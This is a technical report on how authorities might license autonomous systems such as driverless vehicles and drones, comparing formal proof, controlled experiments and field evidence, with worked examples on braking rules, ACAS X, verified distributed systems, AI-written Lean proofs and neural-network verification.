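# Licensing autonomous systems by formal proof, controlled experiment and evidence from operation

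## What a licence must establish, and three ways to establish it

A licence for an autonomous system permits a machine that makes its own decisions, such as a driverless car, delivery drone, train or hospital robot, to do specified tasks under specified conditions and rules of use. The licensing authority, which may be a transport department, an aviation regulator or a military command, needs grounds for believing that the machine will behave acceptably without a person directing it. Engineers can provide those grounds by mathematically proving properties of a model of the system, by running experiments under conditions they choose, or by recording how the system performs in its real environment.

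The driver's licence is the everyday model. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to military machines, in work done at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. A driver's licence lets its holder drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Motorcycles and buses need separate licences, and an ordinary licence does not allow its holder to run a limousine service. Licences can also carry more detailed conditions. In Maryland, according to a companion volume by Tate and colleagues, a new driver could not carry passengers under 18 from outside the immediate family for the first 151 days without a qualified supervisor. The issuing authority considers evidence such as the applicant's age, a driving course, a road test and any earlier record. This evidence does not prove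 that the applicant will never crash. The standard, for Tate and colleagues, is "a sufficient degree of assurance for the purposes at hand", so evidence that suffices for a slow shuttle on a private campus may fall well short for a lorry on a motorway.

The comparison has a weak point, because driving tests rely on an assumption about people. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, observe that road law regulates vehicles and drivers separately. Vehicles must meet performance standards in well-defined contexts. Drivers must know the rules and complete a simple test course, on the assumption that a person who can do this can also handle real roads. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the minimum age, supervised instruction and examiner's brief assessment stand in for maturity of judgement, and they suffice because society has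 long experience of human abilities and also requires insurance. No test does the same for a machine, so half an hour of faultless driving would not establish that a car can handle conditions it did not meet in the test.

There may still be reasons to keep driving exams. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such familiar routines may build trust better than technical checklists. But an exam could build public trust without producing much good evidence about the system.

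In practice, licensing requirements vary widely. The United States has no unified federal certification for driverless vehicles. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026. Georgia and North Carolina require registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require self-certification, a plan for dealing with the police, and reporting. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit before a vehicle operates, but the permits differ. California ties its permit to a certified set of operating conditions, Pennsylvania lets the developer define the conditions but requires a new application to expand them, and Texas defines none.

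### The system and its requirements

Some definitions of autonomy are stricter than others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside human supervision and control. The paper also distinguishes the scope of autonomy from its level. For example, a vacuum cleaner that also schedules its own cleaning has more scope than one that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) uses a stricter definition, under which an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment, while an automated system performs the specific actions its designers gave it.

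A conventional machine has to carry out commands faithfully, but an autonomous one must also "dependably command itself", as Tate and colleagues put it. This extra requirement makes licensing hard. David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, in an appendix to the companion volume by Tate and colleagues, give the example of a robot that plans its own path. Even if the programmers have coded the planning algorithm exactly as designed, the assessor still does not know whether it finds acceptable paths in all the conditions the licence covers.

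Those conditions make up the operating domain, which engineers often call the operational design domain, or ODD. It consists of the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the licence holds. Scheidt and Piatko's running example is a driverless tractor-trailer, which may use federal and state roads and freight terminals but may not leave the road. Its domain also includes the truck's condition, since every tyre must hold between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch.

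Many such systems contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes why these are hard to assess. A learned component solves its problem most of the time, but it is unclear whether one can count on a solution, or why the component learned the one it did. Some components also keep learning in service, so the machine on the road six months later is not quite the one the authority examined.

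Requirements on behaviour come in two kinds. Safety requirements specify what must never happen, and liveness requirements specify what must eventually happen. At a stop sign, the truck must never enter the junction while crossing traffic is in the way, and it must eventually move off once the way is clear. A truck that stayed parked for ever would meet the safety requirement without making any deliveries.

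The distinction also affects what evidence can show. Once the truck has broken a safety requirement, nothing it does afterwards can undo the breach, so a recording up to that point is enough to show it. No finite recording can show that the truck has broken a pure liveness requirement, because the truck might still move after the recording ends. Engineers can get round this by setting a deadline, say thirty seconds after the way clears, which turns the liveness requirement into a safety one.

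A result from theoretical computer science shows that any requirement a single run of a system either meets or violates can be broken down into safety and liveness requirements. Tate and colleagues cite it as covering any dependability claim, which is a little too strong. Much of what a licensing authority wants to know is about rates, such as whether there is fewer than one collision in ten million kilometres, and the result doesn't cover these claims because they concern many runs at once.

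### Why nobody can test every case

The Department of Defense gives four reasons why an assessor cannot test the system in every situation in its operating domain.

The plainest problem is state-space explosion, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of relevant factors. If twenty features of a road scene matter and each can take just five values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at one per second would take some three million years. The Department puts non-determinism under the same heading, though it is a separate problem. An autonomous system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so each case has to be tested many times.

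Unpredictable environments increase the number of cases to test. Other drivers and pedestrians react to what the system does, and their reactions change the situation it faces next. The system's decisions may also depend on what it encountered earlier, in which case the assessor has to test sequences of situations as well as single ones. Testing sequences of just two situations squares the figure of 95 trillion.

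The Department uses "emergent behaviour" to mean the unintended consequences of interactions between several systems, or between small factors that look insignificant alone. For example, two driverless cars that are each programmed to give way when in doubt could meet at a junction and wait for each other indefinitely. Testing either car by itself would reveal no fault, because each obeys its own rules.

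A test of human–machine communication must include people, because operators hand control to the machine and take it back, and they may misread what it is doing. Certifiers today often assume that an alert operator will make up for the machine's weaknesses. This becomes less plausible as the machine's decisions get harder to follow and contact with it becomes more intermittent. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, therefore expects authorities to license particular combinations of human and machine in some cases.

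Autonomy aggravates these difficulties, but as Tate and colleagues acknowledge, none of them is unique to autonomous systems. Early in its strategy, the Department of Defense treats testing all possible states as standard practice, but later it calls it misguided to believe that current software has been exhaustively tested. The later passage is surely right. Ordinary software also goes into service with most of its cases untested, but a person has usually been there to monitor it and switch it off, and autonomy removes that person. The list of difficulties is more than a decade old, but Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the engineering body IEEE, still found that autonomous systems challenge existing verification methods.

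If most cases must go untested, the evidence has to support conclusions about them. Tate therefore thinks testers should measure the system's reasoning as well as its performance. A drone that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it as a tree, failed to understand that trees are impassable, or planned a bad path. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. The collision looks the same in each case, but the remedy and the outlook for the next flight differ. A system that consistently acts for the right reasons deserves some confidence in new situations too. The proposal is attractive, but it requires instruments that can tell these failures apart by examining the system's internal workings, which is hardest with learned components.

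### Claim, evidence and argument

The 2016 framework organises all this around what Tate and colleagues call a dependability case, also known as an assurance case or, if it covers only safety, a safety case. It consists of an explicit claim about the system, evidence bearing on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. Broad claims rest on narrower ones. For example, the claim that the system will not crash into obstacles might depend on the claim that it can detect man-made structures during flight. The licence rests on a collection of such cases, each valid for stated missions and conditions.

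Tate and colleagues list five types of evidence:

- design for certification, by which they mean formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying a system
- performance on tests
- comparison of the system's behaviour, in tests or in the field, with predicted and ideal behaviour
- earlier certification of related claims
- the system's operating history in similar contexts

They would also consider the developer's track record and earlier successful uses of individual modules, such as a motion planner.

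The list mixes sources of evidence (proofs, tests and operating history) with ways of using it. Comparison with ideal behaviour is a way of judging the results of tests and operation, and it needs a test oracle, an independent standard of acceptable behaviour. Earlier certification reuses existing evidence, which has its own hazards. For example, Scheidt and Piatko describe a drone with a licensed system for locating itself and a licensed path planner that follows major roads and avoids trees and wires. Together, the two licences do not ensure that the drone will avoid a car coming along the road.

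The framework is best read as a statement of what an assessor must have. It does not settle how much evidence is enough, and Tate and colleagues acknowledge that even the work on safety, the most advanced in the field, offered few concrete mechanisms for generating the arguments or for combining licences for modules into a licence for the whole system.

The term "evidence-based licensure" has caused some confusion because one project used it in two senses. The main report uses it broadly, to cover proofs, tests and operating history together. In the companion volume by Tate and colleagues, Scheidt and Piatko use it for one of three approaches to licensing, alongside formal proof and controlled experiment, and explain it as observing performance in suitable conditions, including "in the wild". The appendix does not keep to this narrow sense, since its "evidence-based assurance plan" for the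 truck includes mathematical proofs. The narrow sense also suggests, oddly, that a proof is not evidence. From here on, this report uses the term in its broad sense and calls the record of a system doing its real work in its real environment "field evidence".

### The three routes

Scheidt and Piatko's division is worth keeping even without their label, because the three routes examine different objects and put different people at risk.

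| Route | What is examined? | How far does the result reach? | Who bears the harm if the system fails meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A mathematical model of the system | Every behaviour of the model, given the stated assumptions | Nobody; a failure is a counterexample on paper |
| Controlled experiment | A sample of trials | The trials themselves and, by statistical inference, the situations they fairly represent | Nobody in simulation; test staff and participants in physical trials |
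| Field evidence | The working fleet | The conditions the fleet has met, in the proportions in which it met them | Users and bystanders, many of whom never agreed to take part |

Proof can establish more than the other two methods about the thing it is applied to, but it is applied to a model of the system. Charisi and colleagues judge a full proof for a complete, complex system unrealistic, partly because of learned components and partly because of complexity, though engineers can still prove things about core parts. Experiments test the real machine or a simulation of it, but they are limited by the numbers described above. Scheidt and Piatko conclude that a test plan consisting only of controlled experiments is infeasible for all but the simplest autonomous systems.

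Field evidence comes from the system being licensed, doing the work it is meant to do. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), one of the researchers points to a selection bias in early records: companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. A good record there is evidence about performance in those environments, and comparing it with the record of human drivers, who drive nearly everywhere, makes the system look better than it should. A system also needs permission to operate before it can build up a record of operation. Authorities can solve this problem by granting a narrow licence first and widening it as evidence comes in.

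The Department of Defense assumed in 2015 that no single method would be adequate. The truck example in the companion volume by Tate and colleagues shows how different methods might be used within one vehicle. The plan calls for using a theorem prover to show that the path planner cannot deadlock, and for proving that its code is correct. Detection of other cars is checked by ride-along testing, and detection of stop signs is tested in emulation, then in the laboratory, then on cars. Of the five components in the plan, only the path planner has an entry under formal methods.

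## Formal proof: how it works and what it depends on

A path planner suits formal proof because every part of a proof must be exact, and engineers wrote the planner's rules and can restate them exactly. The engineer writes down the property the system must have, builds a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and states the model's assumptions. Then the engineer, usually with software, shows that the property holds for every behaviour the model allows. This last step has traditionally taken most of the labour, but errors in the earlier steps do more damage because a flawless proof can rest on them without anyone noticing.

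### From a requirement to a theorem

The oldest kind of specification says that if a precondition holds when a piece of code starts, a postcondition must hold when it finishes. James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki, in an appendix to the companion volume by Tate and colleagues, trace this approach to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. It works for a program that calculates a route and stops, but a controller that runs all day and reacts to events never reaches a postcondition. Amir Pnueli therefore proposed specifying such systems in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The truck's liveness requirement at a stop sign becomes "always, if the way is clear, the truck eventually moves off".

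Edmonson and Chaki also observe that a proof's preconditions correspond naturally to the restrictions a licence imposes. If a proof that a drone keeps clear of buildings assumes winds below 10 metres per second, the authority can make that wind limit a condition of the licence.

The model has to describe whatever could affect the property. For a machine that moves, this usually means a hybrid system, which combines a program that makes decisions at separate moments with a physical body whose speed and position change continuously in between. Engineers let other traffic, sensor readings and the pilot's actions vary in any way within stated limits, rather than trying to predict them, so that one proof covers difficult cases as well as typical ones.

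### Searching and deducing

Model checking proves a property by exhaustive search. The software starts from the model's initial states and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. In the earlier example of two driverless cars that each give way when in doubt, the pair has only 16 joint states if each car can be approaching, waiting, crossing or gone. The model checker confirms that the two cars never cross at the same time. It also finds that they may never cross at all, and it returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run that breaks the requirement. In this run, both cars approach and then wait forever.

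The model has finitely many states, so an endless run must return to a state it has already visited. The model checker can therefore establish that the wait is endless by finding a path that leads into a loop, which represents an infinite run.

State-space explosion is a problem for model checkers, as it is for testers. Early tools stored every state separately, so they could handle only small systems. According to Edmonson and Chaki, later tools can handle enormous and sometimes infinite state spaces by using formulas to represent whole sets of states, merging states whose differences don't matter, and exploiting symmetry between interchangeable parts. Bounded model checking looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps. It is very good at finding bugs, but a clean result doesn't rule out violations beyond that number of steps.

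In theorem proving, a person or a program deduces the property from the description of the model, and software checks each inference. The method can cover all real-valued speeds and distances at once, but somebody usually has to supply the key idea. This is often an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step, and implies the desired property. A successful attempt produces a proof that anyone can recheck. A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a counterexample, because the property may be false or the prover may have missed the argument.

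Both methods have probabilistic variants. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of an event from a model whose steps carry probabilities, so its answer is only as accurate as those probabilities. Statistical model checking, despite its name, is a kind of experiment that runs many random simulations and counts how often the property holds.

### A robot that must stop

Suppose a delivery robot drives at speed v straight towards an obstacle at distance d. Its controller runs every t seconds and either brakes with deceleration b or accelerates at a. The robot must stop before it hits the obstacle, so d must never fall below zero.

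A robot moving at speed v and braking at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A rule that lets it accelerate whenever it has at least that much room is unsafe, because within one control interval the robot can become unable to stop in time. Suppose v is 10 m/s, which is fast for a delivery robot but keeps the arithmetic simple, and b is 5 m/s². The robot then needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts exactly 10 metres from an obstacle and accelerates at 2 m/s² for a control interval of 0.1 seconds, it will be 8.99 metres away and moving at 10.2 m/s, and will need 10.4 metres to stop.

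The rule has to allow for a full interval of acceleration before the next chance to brake. During that interval the robot covers tv + at²/2 and reaches a speed of v + at, from which it needs a further (v + at)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition under which it may accelerate:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(at²/2 + tv)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 10 + 1.4 × 1.01, or about 11.4 metres.

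The proof that the rule is safe uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the robot always has room to stop. The proof assumes that this holds at the start. If the robot then brakes for s seconds, it travels vs − bs²/2, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. If it accelerates, the rule has already checked that enough room will remain at the end of the interval, and accelerating for less time requires less room. Since v²/(2b) can't be negative, neither can d. Because the proof uses symbols instead of specific values, it holds for every speed, braking strength and control interval, which no number of test runs could establish.

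Suppose rain reduces the robot's braking to 2.5 m/s², but the controller still calculates with 5. Braking alone now takes 20 metres from 10 m/s. If the robot is 11.4 metres from the obstacle when it accelerates, as its rule permits, and it brakes a tenth of a second later, it hits the obstacle at about 7.2 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees that the robot will stop in time only if its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². With 2.5 in the rule, the robot would have stopped accelerating 21.8 metres from the obstacle and come to rest safely.

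### A metro, a cockpit adviser and a software pilot

The standard example of successful formal proof is the train control software for line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with no drivers. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents it as a successful use of the B method in a large project. With B, engineers prove the software while they build it. They begin with an abstract description of what the program must do and an invariant it must preserve. They then write increasingly detailed versions, proving at each stage that the new version conforms to the previous one. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a translation program to convert it. On line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B models became 86,000 lines of Ada code.

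Engineers at the company that makes the B tool report that no bugs were found after the proof was complete, either in three rounds of validation and site testing or once the trains were running. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), from the same company, reports over 25 years of reliability and quotes an official of the Paris transport operator saying in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". The company has an obvious interest in reporting success, and "almost perfect" is slightly weaker than no bugs, but 25 years of passenger service is still a serious record. The line is also about as easy an environment as an autonomous vehicle could have. The trains run on their own track, mostly underground, with doors along the platform edges, so assumptions about what might be in front of a train are much easier to keep true than on a street.

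The ACAS X software was too big to prove directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing the system to replace TCAS, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb or descend. ACAS X chooses its advice using a precomputed table of scores that balance the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions.

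In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) independently derived the positions and speeds at which each kind of advice is safe, meaning that the aircraft cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other if the pilot complies. They proved these safe regions correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and then compared them with the advice in the table.

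The reasoning is similar to that used for the robot. For an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the slowest response permitted in the model is to wait five seconds, accelerate upwards at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing at that rate, and then hold the rate. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft higher, so an intruder far enough below the slowest path is safe. From level flight, this path takes about ten and a half seconds to gain 100 feet. If the other aircraft is at the same height and the two are closing head-on at 1,000 knots, the instruction has to come by the time they are about three nautical miles apart.

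The comparison revealed cases where the then-current version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with the safety theorem. In each case, a pilot in the model could follow the advice and still come too close to the other aircraft. These conflicts are not necessarily design faults, because ACAS X accepts some risk to avoid interrupting pilots too often, and some early advice is acceptable because the system can strengthen it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also derived regions for advice that a later instruction can correct, and found more unexpected behaviour. Each conflict gives the developers exact positions and speeds to investigate.

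The proof assumes that the two aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity relative to each other, that the intruder's vertical speed never changes, and that the pilot follows instructions. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions on the flight paths weaken the guarantee. A theorem that assumes pilots follow the on-board advice would also not have covered the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later modelled the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can make its own decisions (*Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, 2022).

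ACAS X only advises a pilot, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, applied model checking to software that replaces the pilot. Their approach depends on separating high-level decisions from the autopilot that carries them out. The autopilot handles continuously varying positions and speeds, but the decision-making software mostly receives alerts that are either on or off, such as a warning that another aircraft is approaching. This leaves a discrete set of states for the model checker to search.

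They wrote the decision-maker as a rational agent, a program made up of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a stored statement such as "near an aerodrome", and it may be false. Many model checkers need an engineer to build a separate model of the program first. This one ran the program itself through every combination of incoming information. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated three of the British Rules of the Air into logic and verified that the agent satisfied all of them:

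- If it believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes it is heading right.
- If it believes it is making a navigational turn near an aerodrome, and has not been told otherwise, it does not believe it is heading right.
- If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi.

Translating rules into logic can also reveal inconsistencies in them. The first two rules, read literally, conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. Their logical versions are compatible in that situation only if a turn to avoid a collision doesn't count as a navigational turn.

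Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to prove that a satellite's decision-maker would, under suitable conditions, always get the satellite back on its path after a disturbance. The proof failed and led them to several bugs. In one, a message ordered the satellite to a new position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, and it could then try to go to two places at once.

These proofs cover the agent's choices but don't establish what happens as a result. A search-and-rescue robot that leaves a building because it believes nobody is there has satisfied its specification, even if a survivor is lying under the rubble. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this by arguing that no model of the real world can be exact, and that it matters whether a machine caused harm knowingly or because it was misinformed. They also point out that the safety case for a crewed aircraft includes the assumption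 that the pilot means well, whereas an assessor can check an agent's intentions. This is a real advantage but, as they recognise, an authority also has to know how often the agent's beliefs are true. In many current machines those beliefs come from a neural network, and assessing one requires different methods.

### Bugs in verified systems

Software that stores data on several computers at once is a good test of what proofs are worth in practice. Such distributed systems need intricate protocols to keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose developers had produced machine-checked proofs covering the code as well as the design. They read the code and specifications, ran the programs while disrupting the network and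 file system, and found 16 bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, the hardest part to get right, even though they looked specifically for them.

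Many of the shim bugs were ordinary. One server assumed that a client's request would arrive in one piece and failed when it received only part of one. Another program accepted duplicate messages and applied the same update again, which could overwrite newer data. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified program itself, whose proof did not cover memory use. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory.

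The bugs in the tools and specifications undermined the guarantee, though they didn't make the existing servers misbehave. A build tool for a system called IronFleet read only the first message in the verifier's report, so it missed a later one saying that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, the tool would pass any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to remove the protection against repeats, and the altered program still passed. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't regard this protection as part of what they had set out to prove, but application programmers who expected the proof to cover it would still have been wrong.

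For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified programs were research prototypes and the others were large products with many more features and users. In a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is a fair criticism of any claim that proof is the best use of an engineer's time, and the study does not answer it. A licensing authority is concerned more narrowly with what a particular proof covers and what it leaves out. Here, the proofs seem to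 have protected the parts they covered, and the problems arose at the boundaries of those parts.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the verified parts did so well because proof adds a layer of redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. The shim has no such protection, so a single programming mistake can cause a failure.

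### Can engineers check the assumptions?

Defenders of formal proof can reply that all these failures involved assumptions, which engineers can list and check. The study partly supports this reply. The components responsible for the bugs typically amounted to only a few hundred lines of code, so a tester who accepts the proof has much less to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these components, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the verified code.

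The robot shows what such a list might look like.

| Assumption in the braking proof | How it could fail | What an engineer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Rain, wet leaves, worn tyres | Measure braking on each surface; use the worst figure or restrict the licence |
| The controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds | An overloaded processor | Analyse the worst-case running time |
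| The robot never overestimates the distance | Glare, or an object the sensor misses | Test the sensor and add its largest error to the required distance |
| The obstacle stands still | A pedestrian | Change the model and the specification |

The first three rows call for ordinary engineering, though the sensor may need a great deal of it. A run-time monitor could also check some assumptions while the robot is working. The assumption about the pedestrian is harder to justify, because no test can ensure that people will stand still. No controller can guarantee that there will never be a collision either, since somebody may walk into a robot that has already stopped. Engineers therefore often prove a weaker property, that the robot is not moving when contact occurs. If pedestrians approach at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot needs about 3.2 metres more room, because it takes 2.1 seconds to accelerate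 for one interval and then stop. The authority has to judge whether this weaker property is good enough for a crowded pavement.

The reply has a limit because people can check only the assumptions they have noticed. A theorem prover exposes some of the others, because a deduction that needs an extra premise will fail without it. But some assumptions are built into the model. If the model represents a client's request as a single object, no step in the proof will reveal that half of the request could arrive late. Antithesis makes a similar point in *finding bugs in raft implementations*, arguing that programs based on a well-known protocol with a formal specification are only as sound as their implementers' assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software testing, but the bugs in the shim layers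 support its claim.

Specifications are harder to check than assumptions about brakes, because there may be nothing to compare them with except what people wanted. Fonseca and colleagues tried two techniques. One is to break the program deliberately, as they did with the seven altered lines, and see whether the proof fails. If it still succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. The other is to prove consequences of the specification and see whether they are acceptable. Combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counting program, they proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation, which is unacceptable. A similar check on the robot's braking specification would show that a parked robot satisfies it, so the specification lacks a liveness requirement.

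### Proofs written by AI

One of the main objections to theorem proving used to be the labour it required. In 2026 AI greatly reduced that labour, at least in mathematics. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's Claude model wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which filled about 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

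*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's next experiment, in which 1,000 agents worked on the Fermat problem without the specialised platform used in September or a researcher to steer them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one. They had some help, including 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved.

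An assessor can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because Lean's kernel, the program that checks each inference, rejects a false step whether a person or a machine wrote it. The assessor still has to trust the kernel and the tools around it, and IronFleet's build tool shows why those tools need scrutiny too. If the same methods work as well on control software as on mathematics, which these projects did not test, developers could prove much more of a system. They could also repeat the proof after every software update, a task that has made verified software hard to change.

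It is less clear that AI makes it easier to write a correct specification. In the second Fermat experiment, people supplied the 60 statements that the agents had to prove and the definitions those statements use. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. There is no agreed way to translate "drive safely through a crowded market" into a formula, and Lean can't check whether a formula captures what a pedestrian or regulator means by it.

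There are some grounds for optimism, because translating a proof into a formal language can expose missing assumptions. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports many errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints and dropped hypotheses (assumptions that somebody forgot to state), but 34 deviations were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to take an alternative route. Forgotten assumptions matter in engineering too, and formalization can catch them because they are missing from the argument. It would not catch a false assumption that everyone had written down, such as a braking figure that holds only in dry weather.

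When proofs take little effort to produce, specifications should also be easier to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tries to break programs by changing them at random. On one IronFleet function, it needed an average of 8,015 attempts to find a harmful change that still passed verification. AI agents could choose more promising changes and check far more of them. But if the same AI writes a program and its specification, it may misunderstand the same thing in both, and the proof will then succeed despite the error. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who did not write a specification write the tests for it.

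## Proof for systems that contain neural networks

The first step in a formal proof is to write the specification, and nobody can do this for a camera-based pedestrian detector. The network should report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image, but a verifier needs this requirement as a formula about pixel values, and nobody has such a formula. Engineers who had one could apply it directly to the camera's output instead of using the network.

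The next step, building a model, is easy. A network is a long calculation with known numbers, called parameters, so the file that stores it is already an exact mathematical description. Deduction is harder because the proof needs an invariant. An engineer who writes a braking rule can explain why it works, and that explanation supplies the invariant, but training produces thousands or millions of parameters with no explanation of why they work.

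Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) point out in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that the lack of a specification also causes problems for unit tests and modular design, which depend on specifications too. Engineers can still verify a narrower property of the network, prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the network's errors are small, or have a simpler, proved controller take over when the network steers towards danger.

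### Bounding a network's output

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A two-neuron network adapted from an example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is small enough to verify by hand. Its input x is a car's sideways position in metres from the centre of the lane, with negative numbers to the left. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose y must never exceed 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

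The verifier starts by passing the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first neuron receives a number between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement. The two neurons are never positive together, so y can never reach 2, but the verifier misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

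It therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement always holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative over the region being verified can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds, which often show that a neuron's output is always positive or always zero over the region. They check separate cases only for the neurons that remain undecided.

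### How large a network can be verified?

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system described in the previous section. Its developers had trained 45 networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

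Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU have an incorrect value temporarily, repairs it, and splits into cases only if the same ReLU keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took over four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not guaranteed to be sound.

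Verifiers have improved enormously since then. In the 2026 competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Across the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between types of network:

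| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A neural network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of the questions about transformers less than a thousandth as large. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. The size of the input region also matters, and some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change.

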